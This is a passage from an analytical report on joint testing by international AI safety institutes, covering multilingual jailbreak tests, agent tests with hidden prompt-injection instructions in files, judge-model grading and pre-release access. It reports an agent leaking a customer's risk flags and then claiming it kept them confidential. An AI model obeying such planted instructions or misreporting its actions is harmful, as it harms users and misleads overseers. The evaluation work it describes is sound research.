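The guidance doesn't cover how to build a new test or how to interpret results. Two institutes could follow it, agree on a score and still disagree about whether the model is dangerous. The American draft has a section on analysing and reporting results, but that doesn't settle how much risk a government should accept.

The guidance also leaves out whole kinds of test, which the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) lists. They include attempts to break a model's safeguards and tests of propensities, meaning what a model tends to do as opposed to what it can do. A model that can write a convincing fraudulent email may refuse nearly every request for one, so a capability score alone is weak evidence of how often users will get such an email. Even the pilot's SQuAD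 test falls partly outside the guidance, because the Network chose it to measure a propensity to invent answers.

Uplift studies, which measure how much better people perform a task with AI than without it, are also excluded. NIST covers them in a separate draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), where SI appears to stand for "super intelligence". It opened the draft for comment in November, and the comment period runs until 22 February 2027.

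The guidance's largest omission is probably agents. Many of the rules still apply to them, but a fault in the scaffolding or the closed environment can look like a failure by the model. The Network had run a joint exercise on agents a year before it issued the guidance. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, describes that exercise. AISI says the members will pay particular attention to agents in their next round of best practices.

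## Dividing tests by language, risk and setting: the 2025 exercises

In the 2024 pilot, three institutes duplicated one another's tests. For the next two joint exercises, in February and July 2025, the Network divided the work. Singapore ran most of the tests in February and half of the programme in July, and other members took on languages or settings. The reports on both exercises list nine of the Network's ten members as participants, all except the American institute.

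### Ten languages, February 2025

The second exercise tested whether safeguards that work in English also work in other languages. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led it, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The institutes chose two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, and ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu.

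*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a full set of 699 prompts. Of these, 251 were jailbreaks, which try to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards or earlier instructions. Another 148 dealt with privacy, and there were 100 each on violent crime, non-violent crime and intellectual property. The members translated more than 6,000 prompts by hand or by machine and had native speakers check them.

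Singapore ran the prompts on the models in all ten languages. Japan and Australia repeated the Japanese and Mandarin tests on their own systems to see whether the computing environment changed the results. A judge model and staff at the institutes both graded the answers as acceptable (safe and relevant) or not, with each team grading in languages it knew. Where the human and model grades differed, the human grade counted.

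Safeguards were slightly weaker outside English. On average, 85.1% of one model's answers were acceptable and 73.7% of the other's, and in every language both models stayed within about 10 to 15 points of their English scores. Safeguards were weakest against jailbreaks, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili at least one of the models handled only about half of them acceptably. On privacy, by contrast, English scored 8 points below the best other language for one model and 14 points below for the other.

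The judge model usually erred by accepting harmful answers because they began with a warning. One prompt asked about running a DNA test on a lock of a named man's hair. The tested model explained what the test would need and suggested consulting a lawyer. The judge accepted the answer because it was factual and included a warning, but the human grader rejected it because it helped with the request. The judge disagreed with human graders on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15.0% of the Telugu ones. The rate was above 5% in six of the ten languages. In Japanese, this disagreement was larger than the gaps between languages that the exercise was meant to measure.

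A second difficulty is that a translated prompt may no longer test the same thing. Canada's team translated its prompts into Hong Kong Cantonese but graded the answers as they would apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt on copyright violations involved T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. Canadian copyright in Eliot's work ended in 2016, so helping with this request would not have violated copyright there.

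### Agents in nine languages, July 2025

The third exercise tested AI agents. The Network published the results alongside a meeting in Vancouver, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the United Kingdom led another on cybersecurity. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account of both.

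For the Singaporean strand, the institutes put together 156 tasks, 77 on fraud and 79 on leaks:

- In 93 tasks the user asked for something harmful, such as finding a fake passport. The agent passed if it refused.
- In 38 tasks the request was harmless, but a file or web page that the agent had to open contained a hidden instruction, for example to send the user's money to a stranger. The agent passed if it didn't carry out the instruction.
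- In 25 tasks the request was harmless but easy to handle unsafely, such as posting a batch of tweets when one of them contained a password. The agent passed if it did the job safely or asked the user first.

The tools were simulated, so an agent that tried to transfer money didn't move any. Most of the tasks came from public test sets. Kenya wrote ten new ones on fraud, including one that told the agent to pose as customer service at the phone company Safaricom and ask a customer to change a mobile-money PIN through a fake link.

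Members translated the tasks and parts of the tools into eight languages. Singapore then ran two agents, one built on a larger closed-weight model and the other on a smaller open-weight model. It sent out the full record of each run, including the agent's reasoning, its use of tools and its final answer. Institutes each graded the records for one to three languages, with 312 records per language.

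| Language | Graded by | Larger agent, passes | Smaller agent, passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | Singapore, checked by Australia, Japan and South Korea | 57% | 24% |
| Japanese | Japan | 52% | 25% |
| French | France | 51% | 35% |
| Kiswahili | Kenya | 51% | 20% |
| Hindi | Singapore | 48% | 26% |
| Farsi | Canada | 47% | 21% |
| Korean | South Korea | 40% | 20% |
| Mandarin | Australia | 39% | 27% |
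| Telugu | Canada | 33% | 14% |

The Japanese and Mandarin figures combine separate results for the three kinds of task, and the Telugu figures are approximate. Across all nine languages, the larger agent passed about 46% of the tasks and the smaller one about 23%.

These low rates partly reflect failures that did no harm, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless request or couldn't operate its tools. About 30% of the harmless tasks in English failed because the agent couldn't carry them out.

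A model can also seem safer in a language because it is less capable in it. The smaller agent did 8 points better in Farsi than in English on the leak tasks, and Canada's team suspects that it was worse at following hidden instructions in Farsi. The team expects models to become less safe in Farsi as they get better at the language. It found the more familiar problem in Telugu, where both agents carried out the Safaricom request they had refused in English.

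### What the gaps between languages prove

With only 156 tasks, chance alone can move a score by several points. If the tasks are independent, the standard error of a pass rate *p* over *n* tasks is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). A pass rate of 46% has a standard error of √(0.46 × 0.54 / 156), or 4.0 points, and a 95% margin of error of about 8 points. At 23%, the margin is about 7 points. The February exercise had more than four times as many prompts in its full set, so an 85% score there has a margin of less than 3 points.

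The difference between two languages' scores is less certain than either score alone, because both scores have a margin of error. For two pass rates near 46%, each with a margin of 8 points, the margin on the difference is 8 × √2, or about 11 points.

The larger agent's six highest scores, from English down to Farsi, lie within 10 points of each other. Chance would typically produce a spread of about 10 points even if the agent's true pass rate were identical in those six languages, so their order means very little. Telugu is 24 points below English, a gap that is hard to attribute to chance even though these are the lowest and highest of nine scores. Korean and Mandarin are 17 or 18 points below English, which is outside the 11-point margin but only borderline after allowing for the choice of the highest score as the comparison.

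This calculation treats the languages as separate samples, although the institutes used the same tasks in each. Comparing the results task by task is more precise. South Korea's team published the counts for 239 pairs of English and Korean runs. The agents passed both runs in 62 pairs, failed both in 118, passed only the English run in 50 and passed only the Korean run in nine.

The difference is (50 − 9)/239, or 17 points. Its standard error is √(50 + 9 − 41²/239)/239, or 3.0 points, so the margin is about 6 points instead of 11. The margin could rise to about 8 because each task appears twice, once for each agent, but this is still far below 17. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the Korean result. Reporting the same count for every pair of languages would have made the exercise much more informative without extra runs.

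Besides chance, differences in grading could explain a gap between languages. Apart from English, each language had its own graders, and most institutes graded only one. On the 13 fraud tasks with hidden instructions, Kenya's graders passed the larger agent on all 13 in Kiswahili, while Australia's passed it on only one in Mandarin. The agent may have behaved differently in the two languages, or the two teams may have applied the rules differently.

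The English results suggest that this happened at least occasionally. For the smaller agent on the 25 harmless tasks, Japan's team reports an English pass rate of 28% (seven tasks) and Australia's team reports 12% (three tasks), though both seem to be describing the same runs. Singapore graded both English and Hindi itself, and the gap between the two languages was only about 3 points for the two agents combined.

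The graders could have measured this problem in advance by all grading the same few dozen English records before starting on their own languages. Seah and colleagues recommend the less demanding step of agreeing early about what counts as a pass in ambiguous tasks. Their example is an agent that sends personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name.

Singapore ran each task only once per agent and language. The 8-point margin already includes chance variation between runs, but without repeat runs nobody can tell how much of the margin it accounts for. Five runs per task would reduce the margin from 8 points to 3.5 if every task had a 46% chance of passing each time, but would not change it if each task either always passed or always failed.

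Translation added errors that more runs wouldn't remove. Canada's team wrote people's names in Telugu script in both the tasks and the tools, but the agents sometimes changed them back into English letters, so the tool found no match. Singapore replaced Safaricom with the Indian company Airtel in the Hindi version, which made the task more realistic in India but less like the Kiswahili one. The members checked the translated tools by hand but couldn't test every function, so broken tools probably caused some of the failures in the non-English scores.

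### Judges, and what France and South Korea varied

Two judge models graded the same records as the human graders. Singapore kept the models' verdicts off the main grading sheets because members had complained after the February exercise that seeing them could influence graders. The larger judge disagreed with the human graders in 15% to 36% of cases, depending on the language, and the smaller one in 23% to 41%. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* gives averages of about 23% and 28%.

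Those averages look worse when compared with a simple baseline. Human graders passed roughly 35% of all runs, so a program that failed every run without reading it would disagree with them about 35% of the time. The smaller judge did only moderately better.

A judge can also produce the right total for the wrong reasons. Japan's team published one judge's English grades for one agent next to the human ones:

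| Kind of task | Passes, human graders | Passes, judge model |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request (93 tasks) | 46 | 61 |
| Hidden instruction (38) | 25 | 10 |
| Harmless request (25) | 17 | 17 |
| All 156 | 88 | 88 |

The judge was too lenient with harmful requests and too strict about hidden instructions, and the two errors cancelled exactly, so an institute that checked only the overall pass rate would have concluded that the judge was perfect. This is a good reason to report the three kinds of task separately, as France's team also recommended.

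France tried to improve the judge's instructions. The original prompt had the judge classify the task before grading the run. The institutes already knew the type of task, so this step could only add errors. France removed it and added a question about whether the agent's tools had failed, which would help to distinguish a safe agent from an incompetent one. It ran the new prompt on a different model that it hosted itself, as a proof of concept.

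South Korea ran the larger agent at eleven temperatures from 0 to 1, five times at each, and found no significant difference in pass rates. It also compared six other open-weight models. Larger models generally passed more often than smaller ones from the same family, with one exception in the fraud tasks.

The Korean team used the two judge models to grade all this because 156 tasks, each run five times at eleven temperatures, would produce 8,580 records for one agent, far more than its staff could read. But a judge that disagrees with people in about a quarter of cases can hide a real effect or create a false one. The team suggested that judge error might explain the one case in which a large model did worse than its smaller version.

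### One baseline, many settings: the cybersecurity tests

In the cybersecurity strand, the British institute, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran the tests, and Canada, Kenya and South Korea joined them for the analysis. The tests covered two open models, called Model E and Model F, on two benchmarks of capture-the-flag puzzles. In these puzzles, the agent has to find a hidden string of text, for example by decoding a file or breaking into a program. Intercode has 79 puzzles, and Cybench has 40 harder ones. The testers used a version of Cybench built by the American institute.

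The three institutes first ran the same baseline to make sure that their setups were consistent. It had a temperature of 0.7, ten attempts at each task, a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and tools for running commands and Python programs. Each institute then changed one setting at a time. Together they varied the temperature, the token limit, the agent's instructions and the tools. This divides the work fairly efficiently, because the institutes share a baseline and none of them has to try every setting.

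To combine the results, the institutes used HiBayES, a statistical framework developed in Britain. Written in the usual form for such models, with *P* as the chance of solving a task, it is roughly

log(*P*/(1 − *P*)) = task + model + temperature + token limit + tools + instructions + (model × temperature)

The "task" term represents how easy each puzzle is, and the framework groups the puzzles by benchmark. The framework therefore treats ten attempts at one puzzle as repeated evidence about that puzzle, whereas a simple average would count them as ten different puzzles. The last term lets temperature affect the two models differently. The institutes tried several versions and chose this one because it fitted the data best.

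The choice of benchmark affected scores the most. In the baseline runs for the comparison of instructions, Model E succeeded in 67.5% of attempts on Intercode and 10.5% on Cybench, and Model F in 56.5% and 8.2%. Changing the benchmark moved Model E's score by 57 percentage points, while the gap between the two models on Intercode was 11 points. Neither new instructions nor removing a tool had a significant effect overall. When the testers removed the Python tool, the agents often ran Python from the command line instead, though they used many more tokens.

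Raising the temperature from 0.55 to 1.15 cut Model E's average score on Intercode by 39% but hardly changed Model F's. This is probably because the testers had restricted Model F to the most probable tokens at each step, which limits the effect of a high temperature.

The recommendations at the end of the cybersecurity analysis reverse the two models, listing Model F as the sensitive one and Model E as largely unaffected, and UK AISI's summary repeats the mistake. This matters little in practice, because the models are anonymous and the advice to try a few settings on each model before the full test is sensible either way. But the error remained even though contributors from nine members worked on the report. A medicines regulator has a stronger reason to check another regulator's report, because it will base its own decision on it.

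The token limit, which had contributed to Singapore's low maths score in the pilot, made almost no difference here. Model E reached the limit in about 81% of its failed attempts on Cybench, but doubling it to 5 million tokens produced hardly any more solutions because the model mostly used the extra tokens to repeat itself. The institutes had recorded how many tokens each successful attempt used, so they could count how many would have fitted within a lower limit without new runs. Both models stopped gaining much before the limit reached 1 million tokens.

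The repeated attempts also show that a single run can be unreliable. Model E had a mix of successes and failures on 39 of the 79 Intercode tasks, and Model F on 45. The uncertainty in the success rate shrank over the first five attempts and then levelled off, so future exercises could probably run five attempts per task and include more tasks.

A serious drawback of a shared baseline is that its faults affect everyone who uses it. The instructions for one Intercode task named the file "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. In another task, both models failed all ten times, at least partly because the test environment couldn't download a file that opened normally in a web browser. A keyword search found signs of such problems in 13% of Model E's failures and 40% of Model F's, although a more capable model might have found a way around them.

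In the pilot, separately built setups had produced different scores, which led the teams to look for the cause. When three institutes use the same faulty task, their scores will agree, so comparing them won't reveal the fault. Canada, Kenya, South Korea and the others found these faults only because they read and searched the records of the runs, so the time members spent on shared analysis was necessary.

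### Languages and settings compared with modules

Each of the Access regulators could review a dossier alone, so dividing it saves them hours of duplicated reading. Dividing tests by language instead gave the Network's members a wider test than any of them could have run alone. Singapore could hardly have graded Kiswahili, Farsi and Telugu to the same standard without Kenya and Canada, however much time it had. There is no sign that the division reduced any institute's workload.

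The results are also used differently. A report on how a drug is made and a report on its clinical trials cover separate questions, and nobody compares one with the other. It does little harm if the Swiss reviewer is stricter than the Australian one, as long as each is competent. The language teams all answered the same question so that their answers could be compared, which meant any difference in strictness directly affected the result. The cybersecurity settings are closer to the language teams than to modules in this respect, but a shared baseline and automatic scoring prevented most of the problem.

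Each team wrote an account of its own language, with pass rates, examples and views on what went wrong. These accounts are the nearest thing in the exercises to an assessment report. But no member wrote one for others to rely on in a decision, and no decision followed. Basing a decision on them would have been difficult anyway, because Vij and colleagues name their two models without revealing which results belong to which, and the July report doesn't name its models at all. A government couldn't tell from either report which product to worry about.

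Peer review was also limited. Australia, Japan and South Korea checked Singapore's English grades, and a second speaker reviewed Canada's Telugu grades, but most languages had few reviewers. Access-style peer review would have been possible, since a Japanese official who can't read Farsi can still question a Canadian explanation of why an agent passed. But it would have taken time that the institutes may not have had for a research exercise.

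### Singapore and South Korea, 2026

After the July exercise, Singapore and South Korea went on to run a two-country test that both divided and duplicated work. They looked at whether agents leak data during ordinary office work, with no attacker involved. The two institutes agreed on the scenarios and grading criteria but built their testing software separately, to see how much that would change the results.

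The first results were discouraging. Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026), published in January, reports that the Singaporean and South Korean institutes each ran 11 scenarios ten times with each of three agents, for a total of 660 runs. The best agent completed 39% of its runs both correctly and safely in Singapore's test and 8% in South Korea's. The institutes agreed on which agent was best and which was worst, but an official asking whether the best one was good enough would have received very different answers from them.

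The two institutes revised the design and repeated the exercise with three different models and 12 scenarios, six written by each. Baek, Noh and colleagues published the results in June in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*. Each institute again ran every scenario ten times per agent. In one scenario, the agent had to schedule a meeting with another company and send round the notes from the last meeting, which included a private reminder to consider suing that company. In another, a pushy customer asked about a late delivery and demanded the supplier's name and prices.

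The table gives the share of runs that met every criterion for correctness and safety. The letters do not refer to the agents tested in January.

| Scenarios written by | Agent | Singapore's software | South Korea's software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | A | 17% | 15% |
| Singapore | B | 58% | 35% |
| Singapore | C | 23% | 27% |
| South Korea | A | 21% | 20% |
| South Korea | B | 36% | 32% |
| South Korea | C | 19% | 18% |

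Five of the six pairs differ by less than 5 points, compared with a 31-point gap for the best agent in January. The new models and scenarios may explain part of the improvement, so the institutes can't credit it all to better coordination.

Agent B on the Singaporean scenarios is the exception. The institutes closely agreed on its safety, with 100% of runs fully safe in one test and 98% in the other, but they disagreed on how often it completed the task. It got everything right in 58% of runs on Singapore's software, which ranked it first of the three agents, and in 35% on South Korea's, which ranked it last. The safety ranking was more stable, with Agent B first on both sets of scenarios in both laboratories.

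Any of several differences could be responsible. In South Korea the agent had to call a special tool to ask the user a question, while in Singapore it could ask directly. Singapore limited the number of steps, and South Korea limited the number of messages. South Korea also used some live services where Singapore used simulated ones. In both countries a language model played the user and sometimes invented facts. In one run it supplied a false booking number and flight times after the agent had said it couldn't confirm a reservation.

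Scoring correctness and safety separately proved useful. In Singapore's runs of the late-delivery scenario, Agents A and C met every criterion for correctness, but none of their runs was fully safe. An agent can also seem safe because it never got far enough to leak anything, so the institutes marked a safety criterion as not applicable if the agent hadn't taken the step it depended on. South Korea had to do this for 19% of the criteria for Agent C on the Korean scenarios.

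Grading improved a great deal. For each task, the institutes wrote 5 to 15 yes-or-no criteria and made them factual where they could. For example, a criterion would be whether an email contained an API key, a kind of password for software, rather than whether it disclosed sensitive information. When people checked a tenth of the runs, they agreed with the judge model on 99.3% of the criteria in Singapore's sample and 95.6% in South Korea's. In January, the judge had disagreed with people on 18% of the safety criteria in both countries.

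The judge also had a record of the agent's actions, which mattered because agents sometimes misreported them. One agent told a customer about the internal risk flags on the customer's account and then noted that it had kept them confidential, so anyone who graded only its summary would have passed it.

Agreement of this kind makes it easier for one institute to accept another's grades without repeating the grading. A second test is still needed, because Agent B scored 23 points lower in one laboratory even though the judge was reliable in both. The institutes found this out by running everything twice, which is the duplication that work-sharing is supposed to avoid. As a compromise, one institute could run all the scenarios and the other could repeat two or three on its own software. They would investigate only if the scores were far apart.

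The Network as a whole doesn't seem to have announced a fourth joint exercise by early December 2026. AISI's account of the Seoul meeting in July mentions no new test. Smaller groups may be easier to organise. In October, Britain and Canada said they would explore coordinated evaluations and staff exchanges between their institutes, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026).

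## Who may test an unreleased model, and what they can pass on

The Network's first two joint exercises used models with open weights, which any member could download and run. An institute that wants to test a closed model before it comes out has to ask the developer, and the developer may refuse.

Medicines regulators rarely have this problem, because a company that wants to sell a drug in all five Access countries must file with each country's regulator. Under the Access procedures, Modules 2 to 5 of the filing should be the same everywhere. An AI developer, however, can launch a model in those countries without first showing it to any institute there.

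Sharing therefore serves a different purpose in the two fields. When the Australian regulator sends Health Canada its report on a trial, Health Canada normally has the trial data too and can look up anything it doubts. If Britain's institute sent a report on an unreleased model to Canada's institute, that report might be the only independent evidence Canada had. It would be more useful than a drug report, but Canada couldn't check it, and the developer would have more reason to object to sharing it.

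### Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, late 2024

In 2024 the American and British institutes were both called the AI Safety Institute, and their reports call them US AISI and UK AISI. They started with something close to reliance. Before Anthropic released the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, the British institute tested a near-final version and shared its results with the American institute, according to Anthropic's model card, as quoted in *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The post infers that the British testers had only shallow access, and warns that users with more time might find dangerous abilities the testers had missed. Google DeepMind, by contrast, had let outside testers turn some of its model's protections down or off.

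That autumn both institutes tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release on 22 October and OpenAI's o1 before its release on 5 December. This is the closest the AI institutes have come to a shared drug review, although they didn't divide the subjects between them. Both covered biology, hacking, and software and AI development, and for Sonnet they also tried to break the model's safeguards. Their summary, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, calls the tests "separate but complementary", while the regulatory news service MLex described them as parallel testing in *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024).

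The American institute relied mainly on public benchmarks, and the British one added many tests of its own. This is a sensible combination. Anyone can repeat a public test, but its answers may have been in the model's training data. A private test avoids that problem, but outsiders have to trust the people who wrote it.

The table gives each model's score, with the best score among the older models tested for comparison in brackets.

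| Test | Institute | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public hacking challenges | US | 32.5% (35%) | 45% (35%) |
| Hacking challenges at "apprentice" level | UK | 36% (29%) | 46% (46%) |
| Improving machine-learning models | US | 57% (48%) | 48% (49%) |
| Software engineering | UK | 66% (64%) | 50% (67%) |
| General reasoning | UK | 47% (35%) | 57% (58%) |

Sonnet did slightly worse than the best older model in the American institute's hacking test and 7 points better in the British institute's. The American gap was one challenge, 13 solved against 14, so it means very little. But each institute used its own set of challenges, so they couldn't have found the cause of a larger disagreement by comparing logs, as the three teams in the 2024 pilot did with their maths scores.

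The clearest sign of a new ability came from o1, which solved 18 of the 40 American challenges, including three on cryptography that no other model had solved.

Scores also changed between the two reports. The institutes compared o1 with four models from the Sonnet report, published a month earlier. Assuming that they ran all four both times, one model's score on the British apprentice-level challenges rose from at most 36% to 46%. In the American test of improving machine-learning models, Sonnet's score fell from 57% to at most 49%. These shifts may have occurred because the institutes had changed their agents to cope with o1. Another government that received only the scores could have mistaken them for changes in the models.

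Even the two published accounts of the o1 test give different scores. The institutes' summary, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, gives o1 36% on the apprentice-level challenges, 10 points below the best older model. The full report, by US AISI and UK AISI (2024), gives both models 46%, and the table above uses the report's figures. A reader in a third country who had only the summary would conclude that o1 was clearly worse at this kind of hacking.

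### How long the tests took and what came out

The institutes say they had "a limited period" of access but don't say how many days. They first ran a small set of practice tasks, read the results and fixed faults in their prompts and software, and then ran the full tests. Some faults remained with o1, so they made more repairs and ran everything again.

The early version of o1 had trouble using tools and formatting its output. It also lacked some of the protections that OpenAI planned to add before release, so the model the institutes tested was not exactly the one the public received. A medicines regulator would have a similar problem if a company changed a tablet after the trials, and would want evidence that the new version behaved like the old one.

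Both institutes gave their early findings to each model's developer before release. They published a full report on Sonnet 28 days after its release and one on o1 13 days after its release. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024), published on release day, mentions the government tests but leaves out the results, so other governments knew about the tests for almost two weeks before they learned the results.

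The British institute published nothing from its biology tests of either model. The American institute reported that Sonnet, without extra tools, did significantly worse than human experts on most of the biology questions. With tools, Sonnet did better than the experts at interpreting DNA and protein sequences.

The full report on Sonnet, by US AISI and UK AISI (2024), warns readers not to treat the results as a sign that the model is safe or suitable for release, as does the report on o1. An Access assessment report, by comparison, leads up to a judgement of whether the drug's benefits outweigh its harms.

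Other parts of the US government also helped the American institute test o1. Specialists from the National Security Agency (NSA) and the country's cybersecurity agency read records of the hacking tests, and the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security advised on biology. Their help made the tests better informed, but it may also make the results harder to pass on, since a security agency has its own rules about what foreigners may see.

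MLex's Hersey (2024), in *First steps for world’s AI safety bodies overshadowed by US, UK uncertainty*, called the tests one of the first real signs of collaboration. Hersey thought that collaboration was threatened because Britain seemed to be moving away from requiring developers to submit models, and because it was unclear what the incoming Trump administration would do with the American institute.

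### Access in 2026

Britain's institute, now called the AI Security Institute (AISI), still has access to unreleased models, though no law compels developers to grant it. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* says that AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, tested several versions of the company's defence against jailbreaks before it released Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to break through AISI's small, weakly defended test network.

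Testers also get different levels of access. When AISI studied whether models would sabotage safety research, it could read the full written reasoning of three Anthropic models, one of them unreleased, but not that of OpenAI's GPT-5. An institute that sees only a model's actions may have to guess why the model took them. Two institutes with different access could therefore disagree about the same model even if both tested it well.

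Three more developers, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, agreed in May 2026 to let the US centre test their models before release, according to JBizNews' *Tech Giants Open AI Models to Government Vetting Before Public Launch* (2026). In Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June and published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), President Trump told several agencies to set up a voluntary testing framework.

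Under the executive order, the developer of a "covered frontier model" can let government testers use it for up to 30 days before any other "trusted partners" receive it. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, explains that the government and the developer choose those partners together. The director of the NSA uses classified tests to decide which models are covered. The order expressly does not create a licence or permit for releasing a model.

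The White House finished the framework by its August deadline. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the framework covers only hacking ability. It also excludes open models, according to Axios's sources in *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026). The Network's exercises have mostly used open models, so they hardly overlap with the American framework.

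Thirty days is a quarter of the 120 days Access agencies allow for their first assessments, peer review and joint list of questions. An institute can run automated tests much faster than a reviewer can read a dossier, but fixing faults and reading transcripts take time. Both institutes wrote in 2024 that they could have drawn firmer conclusions with a longer testing period.

*'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the White House decided not to publish its framework for evaluating AI models, and that outside the government only the companies that may take part know the details. The thresholds and the list of trusted partners are also unknown, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). A&O Shearman's *Trump administration issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* notes that the order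 gives no criteria for choosing the partners. A foreign institute could in principle be one of them, but there is no published rule under which it could apply.

### The American centre

The US institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and more recently the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It has had trouble keeping a director. The government hired one in April 2026 and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). In November the centre still had no permanent head, and the director of its parent institute was filling in.

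*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, reported that the centre had also stopped publishing its research. Congress had begun asking in August why the centre no longer released reports on how safely particular AI systems performed. Its parent institute, NIST, still issues guidance on how to test, including November's draft on uplift studies, but other governments can't use that guidance to find out how a new model performed.

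Two former officials told the Associated Press that the government had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials could soften or hold back findings to please the technology industry. Supporters think the arrangement could bring the centre more influence and money. The centre gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

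The Network's other members lose a source of evidence when the American centre stops publishing. In 2024, the only public biology results from the joint tests were American. If the same two institutes tested a model on the same terms today, with the British still withholding their biology findings and the Americans publishing nothing, a third country would learn about biological risks from them only if one institute shared its results privately.

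There is little sign that the other eight members have had comparable access to unreleased models. A developer doesn't need approval from Australia's AI institute to reach Australian customers, so the institute has to offer something the developer wants in return for access, such as good testers or goodwill with the Australian government.

### Keeping a secret between two agencies

Regulators in the medicines schemes routinely share commercial secrets under confidentiality agreements with each other. In Orbis, the company also signs letters of permission.

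AI institutes could copy most of this. The American order already requires protections for confidentiality, intellectual property and cybersecurity, and against leaks by insiders, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026). But those rules protect models that developers have shown to the American government, and Anthropic has separate agreements with the American and British institutes. Before an institute could pass its findings to a third country, the developer would also have to consent, as a drug company does in its Orbis letter.

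A developer that distrusts an institute can stop giving it access, so an institute has to handle information more carefully than a medicines regulator does, even when the information has the same commercial value.

Some findings are also dangerous in themselves. Unlike a leaked report on a drug's side effects, which could hurt the company's share price, a leaked method for getting a model to help with a cyberattack could hurt people who have never used the model. Governments may classify such findings, and a commercial confidentiality agreement isn't enough for sharing classified material. Classification could divide the Network, because Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States already exchange secret intelligence through the Five Eyes alliance and would find it easier to share classified results with each other than with Kenya or Singapore.

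Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that the developer wants to protect its model while the evaluator wants to protect its unpublished test questions, which would lose their value if the developer trained on them. Regulators seldom face this problem in a drug review, because the company runs the trials and everyone knows what they measured. An AI institute's full logs would be the most useful thing to share for finding mistakes, but they contain many of its questions, so sending them to a colleague puts the test at risk.

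### What the two institutes might share

Thurnherr (2025) makes the most detailed proposal, in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*. Thurnherr starts from the interests of the American and British institutes, which have most of the information because the leading developers are nearby. For each kind of information, Thurnherr considers whether sharing it would build trust, agreement or skills in the Network, whether it belongs to a company, and whether a leak could help someone build more capable models or misuse existing ones. The table compares some of the answers with the nearest equivalents in the medicines schemes.

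| Information | Thurnherr's advice | Nearest equivalent in medicines |
|---|---|---|
| Testing standards and software | share by default | the common dossier layout |
| Pre-release results, sent after release | decide case by case | the finished FDA reviews used in Orbis Type C |
| Pre-release results, sent before release | don't share by default | the reports Access agencies exchange on day 90 |
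| Access to the unreleased model | don't share by default | Modules 2 to 5, which every agency receives |
| Model weights and training secrets | don't share by default | manufacturing details in Module 3 |

The medicines regulators routinely exchange the equivalents of everything in the last three rows. Thurnherr's rules would allow the Network as a whole something like reliance, in which members read a finished report after the model is released, but not work-sharing. The proposal would still allow an institute to share sensitive material with a single trusted ally, as the Americans and British did in 2024.

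Thurnherr also recommends deciding case by case whether to share detailed testing methods. Sharing them would help other institutes learn to test, but criminals could use methods for drawing out a model's dangerous abilities just as effectively.

Thurnherr warned that the advice would need frequent revision as circumstances changed. Thurnherr expected the American and British institutes to gain credibility by being open, but a year later the American centre had stopped releasing even its reports on finished products. The advice would also change if institutes gained the power to demand information, since they would then depend less on the companies' goodwill.

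### Canada's three audiences

ISED distinguishes three audiences in the Canadian institute's 2026 post on disclosure: the public, trusted bodies (such as governments and the Network's members), and the developer, who may need the full details of a weakness to fix it.

For a test about biological weapons, for instance, the public would learn how the evaluator built and checked the questions, perhaps with a few harmless made-up examples. A vetted recipient with a legitimate need might see the real questions. The post would also let the Network's members see how an institute had broken a model's safeguards, so it would allow more sharing of methods than Thurnherr would.

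The two proposals differ partly because they cover different kinds of confidential information. The Canadian post is mostly about the evaluator's own material, such as test questions and attack methods. It doesn't discuss who owns results obtained through private access granted by a developer, or whether an institute may share them before release. Thurnherr treats those as the hardest cases. An institute could therefore follow all the Canadian advice and still be unable to share anything about an unreleased model with its colleagues, because the developer hadn't agreed.

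The post also recommends that evaluators disclose their relationship with the developer. Disclosure would be useful for pre-release tests because an institute that needs the company's permission to test the next model has a reason to judge the current one leniently.

### Should they share more widely?

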